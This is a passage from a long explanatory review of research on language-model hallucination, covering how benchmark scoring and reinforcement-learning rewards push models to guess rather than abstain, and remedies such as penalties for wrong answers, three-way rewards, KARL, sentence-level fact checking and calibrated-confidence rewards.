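Later training can teach a model to abstain where it has such a gap. But according to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks discourage abstaining because they reward guessing, as the exams above do. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, an answer with probability c of being right scores c points on average, so it never scores worse than abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, and over thousands of questions these fractions add up to a higher place on a leaderboard.

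The preprint and the *Nature* article review ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". It rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. An abstention may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose the tester wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident, and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

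c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining, which earns zero points, exactly when c is greater than t.

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses an average of 0.6 points (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that is the penalty for t = 2/3. The *Nature* version gives 3.) The tester can get the same effect without deducting points by awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

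India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, already deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to, and AA-Omniscience deducts one point, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The two papers propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would, and doing this on the mainstream benchmarks instead of adding more specialist hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues call such questions "open rubric".

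### Two small models on SimpleQA

A comparison of two small reasoning models on SimpleQA is the standard example of what accuracy can leave out. OpenAI published the first pair of results below in 2025. The other four rows come from a rerun for the *Nature* article, once with the plain question and once with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
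|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, 2025 | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini, 2025 | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun, plain question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, rerun, plain question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, rerun, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In the 2025 results, o4-mini ranks slightly above GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With the three-point penalty per wrong answer for t = 0.75, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and o4-mini −201. A model that declined every question would score 0, higher than both.

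The rerun is more informative because it compares the same model with and without an instruction to guess. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy and made nearly as many errors. Its abstention rate fell by about 62 percentage points, while right answers rose by roughly 6 points and wrong ones by 56. It had evidently been declining questions it mostly couldn't answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is even an eighth of the credit for a right one, those guesses lowered its score.

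Neither result shows that leaderboards caused o4-mini to guess. OpenAI writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and its argument is about what developers choose to build and keep. OpenAI also released the newer model despite its lower accuracy on this test, which is a counterexample to any strong form of that argument. Being a reasoning model doesn't explain the guessing either. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. But o4-mini declined almost none.

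### How a model comes to answer or decline

Incentives may explain why a model tends to guess, but not why it answers one question and declines the next. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, partly explains the difference. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled questions about people by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, leads the model to reply that it can't answer. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress this default.

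When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the suppression worked and the model answered basketball. For Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, the default stayed on and the model declined to answer. When the researchers then artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because changing the features changed the answer.

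The circuit also misfires without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model lacked the particular fact. The model usually has the facts it needs when a name is familiar, and this kind of hallucination occurs when it doesn't.

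Such misfires should be most common on subjects a model knows only a little about. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. Training on more text gives a model more right answers, but also more names that it recognises and knows little about. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger, and a circuit traced in one older model isn't enough to tell.

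Behavioral tests also indicate that models have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first had GPT-4o answer questions and estimated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned. When GPT-4o was then allowed to abstain, it did so more often when its confidence was lower, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. No one had given it a threshold, but it happened to act much like a test-taker facing the three-point penalty above.

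Other models make less use of this sense. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how often four models without reasoning abstained on SimpleQA questions they had earlier answered rightly or wrongly. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 17% and 14% respectively, so it still answered most of the questions it had got wrong.

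### A model that abstains can escape the bound

The theorem sets a minimum error rate even though it counts "I don't know" as a valid response and allows any number of abstentions in the training text. A model that always abstains makes no errors, so for that model δ must be large enough to bring the minimum down to zero.

Suppose 90% of the birthday questions in the training text come with a date and 10% with "I don't know". A model that always says "I don't know" gives that reply a probability of 100% instead of 10%, so its δ is 0.9. Dates seen only once can hardly make up more than 90% of the examples, so subtracting δ leaves no minimum error rate. The theorem therefore allows a model to be free of errors, but only if it doesn't faithfully imitate its training text.

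Adding more abstentions to the training text would not be enough to remove the errors. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the floor. The model memorises every fact it has seen. For other facts, it says "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its rate of abstention comes from writers, whose admissions of ignorance don't depend on what the model knows.

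The guarantee therefore covers only base models, which have had pretraining and no further training. OpenAI writes that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Miao and Kearns's simulations are consistent with this. When they deliberately disturbed calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, hallucination fell by half in some cases.

Calibration has a narrower meaning here than in the discussion of Humanity's Last Exam, where it meant how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A chatbot that declines to answer whenever it is unsure has a large δ because it departs from its training text, but its stated confidence can still match its accuracy perfectly. So the theorem is not a reason against making models honest about their uncertainty.

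*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger claim of inevitability, a 2024 proof from computability theory by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable function that gives the true answer. By that definition, an abstention also seems to count as a hallucination, unless "I don't know" happens to be the true answer. OpenAI's preprint gives a counterexample for the ordinary meaning of the word. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never make anything up. The two results are compatible because a model that cannot answer everything correctly can still avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer some questions.

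### Whether better grading would be enough

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They examined which kind of scoring would favour a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With ordinary questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% to 9%, but also its accuracy from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% to 14% and its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models.

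When each question stated the scoring rule, the method scored best for every model at every penalty. At a penalty of one point, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. With no penalty, the model's accuracy still rose slightly, from 71% to 73%, but for that case the researchers had replaced the abstention step with one that picked the better of the two answers. The gain there comes from having a second try, so it isn't evidence that caution helps under accuracy scoring.

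In the experiment, all four models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, their scores without the method were negative, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Some models hardly react to penalties for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and a set of school maths problems, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% at the high penalties, and only about a quarter of its decisions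 to answer or abstain were consistent with its reported confidence.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and applied the correct cutoff to their stated confidence instead. This raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where declining every question scores zero. All ten models improved but stayed below zero, because their confidence was also too high. Their stated confidence still contained useful information about their uncertainty, but the models mostly did not use it when deciding whether to answer, so a new marking scheme in the prompt would help little without new training.

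Results on obscure facts are more encouraging. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the prompt invited it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, 22% of its answers were wrong, but it answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half the answers it would have got right. Given the same invitation, the small model Llama 3 8B declined to answer almost every question.

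In their own prompt, the researchers asked for a confidence score, added some principles about truthfulness, and stated payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for an abstention. Under these payoffs, it makes sense to answer only when confidence is above 70%. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and kept about four fifths of its right answers. About 36% of the answers it gave were still wrong, compared with the 30% at most that would be expected if it had judged its confidence accurately and followed the threshold. Zong and colleagues found that the stated reward for abstaining accounted for most of the prompt's effect.

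GPT-5 mini thus adjusted readily on PopQA and SimpleQA but barely at all on Humanity's Last Exam. Differences in the prompts may fully explain this. Alternatively, in line with Anthropic's circuit, an unfamiliar name may be an easy cue to abstain, while a hard physics problem may lack that cue because it is written in familiar terms. If so, models are least able to abstain on the exams that developers often cite.

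Human feedback, like benchmarks, puts pressure on models to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the human raters in RLHF often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on their preferences learns to sound confident, and changing how a leaderboard treats abstentions doesn't change those preferences.

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users don't state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up capacity limit for a lift could injure someone, and a model would have to distinguish such cases without being told the stakes. A test that states the penalty measures whether a model can adjust its caution, which is a narrower skill than judging how much caution a question needs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*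 (2025) applies the same idea to training, with a reward that makes the model respond to a user's stated tolerance for error, including by flagging individual doubtful claims within a longer answer.

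## What reinforcement learning for reasoning does to factual answers

Reinforcement learning changes a model directly through its reward, whereas benchmarks influence models only through developers' choices. Reasoning models are usually rewarded on the same all-or-nothing basis as exam answers, so this training could well teach them to guess. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that it can make models much less likely to abstain, but their results conflict on whether the models also state more falsehoods.

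### Rewarding only the final answer

Verifiable rewards are usually binary and depend only on the outcome, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. For example, a maths answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise.

A common way to turn these rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training procedure scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

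advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are right, five are wrong, and one is "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of +1.73 and every other attempt has −0.58, so training discourages the abstention as much as it discourages each wrong answer.

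If the problem is instead too hard for the model, the eight responses might be seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". All eight get a reward of zero, so none is above or below the average, and training on them doesn't change the model. Although this reward discourages abstaining on problems the model sometimes solves, it never encourages abstaining, even on problems where that would be the best response.

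The choice of problems adds to this. DeepScaleR, a typical training set, has about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, each with an answer. Training on them doesn't expose a model to questions that lack a necessary detail, as users' questions often do.

Checking only the final answer also leaves the chain of thought unsupervised. GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage, so if an attempt contains a false claim but ends with the right answer, training makes the false claim more likely too.

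Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, add a mathematical argument that rewards of this kind cause hallucination. When the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, 99 attempts in 100 give no signal and the other gives a large one, which makes learning unstable. The model also has to keep varying its answers to find the rare correct ones, which raises the risk of false statements. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it to change.

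The last point is correct, but it explains why confident errors survive training, not why new ones would appear. The point about variety fits poorly with several studies reviewed in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), in which reinforcement learning narrowed the range of a model's answers. A simpler explanation is that models become less likely to abstain, which researchers have measured directly.

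### Lost refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on DeepScaleR with verifiable rewards. They gave the models unanswerable questions before and after training, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable maths word problems before training and 8% after it. After training, none of the four models refused more than 16% of the questions in any of three test sets, and most refused about 1% or fewer.

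In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The problem gives the average of the rest and asks for the erased number. The researchers removed the words "starting with 1", which made many answers possible. The trained model assumed, with no basis in the problem, that there were 18 numbers, and after mostly correct algebra it answered 37.

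The scoring counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as a refusal, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words would have failed. That could make all the refusal rates too low, but it probably can't explain a fall from 30% to 8% under the same rule, unless training also changed how the model phrases its doubts.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that also counted caveats and requests for clarification. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers also made exam questions unanswerable, including some from GPQA Diamond, by deleting the background and leaving only the final question.

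In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on. Often the chain of thought included doubts but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't reflect this.

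Neither model in the comparison behind this 24% had gone through reinforcement learning, although the figure is often taken as a result about it. The developers had fine-tuned both models on chains of thought written by stronger models, a method called distillation. A smaller test in the same paper provides better evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each training stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. Abstention improved in most situations during fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then got worse after the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

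### One pair of models, two verdicts

Unanswerable questions test whether a model detects a fault in the question. Closed-book questions about obscure facts more closely resemble the ones that led models to invent birthdays and dissertations, and results on them are mixed.

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve reasoning models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of general-knowledge questions. They grouped the models by training. Some had the full pipeline of fine-tuning on long chains of thought followed by reinforcement learning, and others had only one of the two steps. The table lists the accuracy of the comparison model, then that of eight of the reasoning models.

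| Reasoning model (compared with) | Training | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-V3) | Both steps | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (GLM-4-32B-Base) | Both steps | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (itself, not thinking) | Both steps | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B (Qwen2.5-32B) | Reinforcement learning | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero (Qwen2.5-7B) | Reinforcement learning | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
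| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero (MiMo-7B-Base) | Reinforcement learning | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | Fine-tuning | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (Llama 3.3 70B) | Fine-tuning | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with the full pipeline improved on both tests, while the others mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline reduces hallucination and that either step alone increases it. But they measured accuracy, so if R1 abstained less than V3, it could have made more errors even as its accuracy improved. The Qwen3-32B row compares one model with thinking switched on and off, so it doesn't test the effect of training.

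The researchers also looked for two kinds of failure in the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in slightly different words, sometimes until it runs out of room. DeepMath-Zero, asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, repeated an invented quotation and never gave an answer. In a mismatch between thinking and answer, the chain of thought settles on one thing and the answer says another. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled, with some doubt, on Freddie Keppard and then answered Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

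Flaw repetition appeared in about 6% of the wrong answers from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with the full pipeline, and in 15% to 18% of those from DeepMath-Zero. Mismatches were rarer, appearing in 1% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's wrong answers and 4% to 5% of DeepMath-Zero's. On TriviaQA, repetition affected DeepMath-Zero on roughly one question in ten, so it could account for at most about half of the model's 20-point fall in accuracy. A response that never reaches an answer is more a malfunction than a hallucination, so some of the decline in the table may have little to do with truthfulness.

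Reinforcement learning does not seem to have overwritten the facts. DeepMath-Zero's internal numbers changed very little from those of its base model, while GLM-4-Z1-32B's changed almost 300 times as much on average, yet its accuracy rose. The change in calibration is more worrying. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but grew from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, because DeepMath-Zero became less accurate without becoming correspondingly less consistent.

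Li and Ng found worse results for reasoning models on three other tests: TruthfulQA, a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and HaluEval, which offers two answers and asks which is correct. DeepSeek-V3 did better than R1 on all three, with 53.0% against 45.2% truthful answers on TruthfulQA, 59.1% against 51.1% on HalluQA, and 70.6% against 51.8% correct choices on HaluEval. QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, scored between 23% and 30%, below even the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered only 6.9% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

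OpenAI's o1 was an exception in the same results, beating GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, by about 3 to 8 points on all three tests. Some of the worst scores are also questionable. Random guessing would score about 50% on HaluEval, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, which ignorance alone can't explain. Many of its responses probably failed for another reason, such as never stating a choice in a form that the grader could read.

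Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval responses where V3 was right and R1 was wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. This supports their concern about rewarding only the final answer, but because the sample includes only cases R1 got wrong, it can't show how often R1's reasoning helped.

### Why the studies disagree

Hu and colleagues describe the dispute as one about the full pipeline, which Yao and colleagues found helpful and Li and Ng found harmful. But those two studies both compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, so for this pair they differ in the tests they used, not in the pipeline. SimpleQA and TriviaQA give credit only for knowing the answer, while TruthfulQA's usual grading counts a noncommittal reply as truthful. A model that knows more but hedges less can therefore gain on the first two and lose on TruthfulQA.

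The starting model matters as well. Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so

increase in wrong answers = abstentions lost − right answers gained

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, provide an unusually clear example because they reported the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They trained two models with the same right-or-wrong reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Both models stopped abstaining and became more accurate, but one hallucinated less and the other more. Llama 3.1 8B had abstained on only 6.0% of the questions before training. Its accuracy rose by 17.6 points, and its error rate across all questions fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Qwen2.5-7B had abstained on 32.5%. Its accuracy rose by 14.0 points, but its error rate also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%, because it answered many more questions wrongly instead of abstaining.

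Gao and colleagues rewarded correct facts. Training on mathematics should raise factual accuracy much less, and Yao and colleagues found gains of 0.6 to 4.7 points after the full pipeline. With gains that small, a model would give more wrong answers than before if its abstention rate fell by even five points.

The experiments described here used models from 2024 and 2025. *KARL* dates from April 2026, but its two models are older and small, so it confirms the loss of abstention without showing that the best models of 2026 have the same problem. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on those models because it requires a copy from before the reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models don't release. The effect is avoidable, since GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, declined almost two thirds of the SimpleQA questions in OpenAI's rerun.

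### Adding problems without an answer

The most direct remedy leaves the reward almost as it is and changes the problems. Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems so that they no longer had an answer, for example by deleting a condition or making two conditions conflict. They then replaced 10% of the training set with these and used the following reward:

- 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem
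- 1 for "I don't know" in reply to an unsolvable problem
- 0 for anything else

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located, its refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. The rewritten problems were all mathematical, so the tendency to refuse had spread beyond mathematics.

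The model may now refuse factual questions it could answer. The evaluation can't rule this out, because all its answerable questions were mathematical, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware. The training teaches the model to spot faulty questions but doesn't reward it for recognizing gaps in its own knowledge. If a problem is solvable but too hard for the model, admitting ignorance earns zero, the same as a wrong answer.

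Accuracy in mathematics fell moderately. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on school word problems and from 57% to 50% on a small competition set, and stayed at 72% on a third test. Accuracy fell more when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. When half were, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable problems dropped from about 36% to 25%. A 10% share had too little effect on the smallest model, which still refused only 1% of the researchers' own test problems.

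### Giving errors less than abstentions

A three-way reward addresses gaps in knowledge more directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used otherwise standard GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the earlier group of eight, with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is now −0.375, so the abstention scores above average and training encourages it. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the mean is +0.375 and training discourages the abstention. Training encourages abstention whenever the model's wrong attempts outnumber its right ones, which matches a confidence threshold of 50%.

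Wei and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer from memory, the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward averaged 36.7% right answers and 63.3% wrong ones. With the three-way reward, it averaged 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong, and abstained on the rest. For every 100 questions, the three-way reward therefore led to about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were 10 and 58. Few users would reject that tradeoff, although the model would decline to answer about half of the questions, or two thirds in Qwen's case.

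The size of the reward for abstaining controls this trade. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on questions that came with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

They prefer a reward of zero for abstaining because it gives the highest net score, 37.2. This advantage is partly built into the comparison, since the net score also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 against 49.2. A developer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is before choosing the reward, and a medical service would reasonably choose differently from a quiz app.

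Gao and colleagues found that three-way rewards can also make a model abstain so much that it stops learning. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining gets a positive advantage there. The model can therefore learn to abstain before it has found the answers it is capable of giving. In one run with small training batches, Llama soon abstained on every question. All attempts in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

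Their own method, KARL, makes the reward depend on whether the model seems to know the answer:

| Attempts at the question | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | – | +1 | −1 |

KARL also has two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to try answering. In the second, all questions use the new reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions. When all the questions in the first stage used the ordinary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because training can't reward a response the model no longer produces.

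On Natural Questions, the methods gave these results:

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B: right / abstained / wrong (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: right / abstained / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Right or wrong | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three-way | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

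Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL cut Llama's errors by 38.6 points and still raised accuracy by 4.0. Both figures are relative to the untrained model. Llama's accuracy was 13.6 points lower with KARL than with the right-or-wrong reward. Relative to that reward, KARL removed about two wrong answers for each right answer lost, while the three-way reward removed one and a half.

KARL treats a question as one the model can answer if any of several attempts is correct, even by a lucky guess, and then penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer. This probably explains why KARL leaves more errors than the three-way reward does. But the three-way reward also made Llama abstain 28% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, accuracy was 62.5%.

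Both methods need a single verdict on each response, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge suits long answers poorly.

### Checking every step

Li and Ng's remedy works at the level of sentences. It gives the model questions that come with relevant Wikipedia passages, splits each chain of thought into sentences and has another model compare every sentence with the passages. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither, as with "Wait, let me check". The reward for the whole response is

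1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the average sentence score

A right answer after ten sentences, four supported, one contradicted and five neutral, scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, while a wrong answer whose sentences are all supported scores 1.

The method then corrects the advantage sentence by sentence. If a response did better than its group but contains a contradicted sentence, training makes that sentence less likely while reinforcing the rest. If a response did worse than its group, training still makes its supported sentences more likely. This fixes the fault in ordinary GRPO, which can reinforce a false claim because the response's final answer is right.

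Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems. The model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Much of the gain in maths must come from the maths problems, but their method also beat ordinary GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval with the same mixture of data. Including 2,000 factual questions did not visibly reduce accuracy. With 8,000 factual questions, maths performance fell and the HaluEval score did not improve further.

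The main difficulty is providing evidence, because every factual training question needs passages that cover what the model might say, and the checking model has to judge correctly. A model could also raise its score by stating obvious truths from the passages. Li and Ng found that responses were about as long as with GRPO, so the model at least didn't pad its reasoning. They do not report abstentions, and the reward gives no credit for them. "I don't know" earns zero for the answer, so this method makes reasoning more factual without giving the model a reason to abstain when it lacks the fact.

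### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Wei and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that train models in this way, *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani and colleagues and *Rewarding Doubt* by Bani-Harouni and colleagues. A simple reward with this aim uses the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions:

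reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, so the model loses reward by overstating or understating its confidence. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In principle, then, this reward does not reduce accuracy, whereas under the three-way rewards the model gives up some right answers to get fewer wrong ones. Real training may fall short of this.

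This reward also doesn't remove any wrong answers. It adds a stated confidence as a warning, and someone must then decide which warnings to act on. A program can hide all answers below a chosen confidence, but then the user loses some right answers too. People reading a chat may overlook the number. Developers also can't assume that the model will apply the threshold itself, because many models kept answering on Humanity's Last Exam when their stated confidence was low enough that they should have abstained.

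## What longer thinking does to factual answers

Users and developers can change how much a model thinks before it answers. The model's stored knowledge is the same at every setting, so differences in its answers come from the thinking. In most models tested this way, switching thinking on improves answers from memory. Increasing the thinking further seldom adds many right answers, and in several models from 2025 it added a lot of wrong ones.

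### Why thinking helps at all

One question in FRAMES, a test of mostly multi-step questions, asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. To answer it, a model must know that she was born on 1 July 1961, work out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and identify the British prime minister at that time. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro this question with two limits on its thinking. With 256 tokens, it got only as far as the hypothetical birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan, who was prime minister that year. With 512 tokens, it reached 1968, went through the prime ministers of the 1960s and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

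Thinking also helps with questions that have only one step, though it is less obvious why. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, sampling up to 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, all three models were more likely to get the answer right at least once. The questions labelled as needing several steps, of which there were only about a hundred, didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones.

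Part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler, compared with about 28% for real thinking. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and on this test accuracy fell again with more than about 2,000 tokens of filler.

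Over many attempts, real thinking did better than filler, so its content matters too. Without thinking, the same model gave "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its chain of thought, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. It answered Birendra again, while filler of similar length led to a wrong king. Recalling the first nine kings seems to have helped the model recall the tenth.

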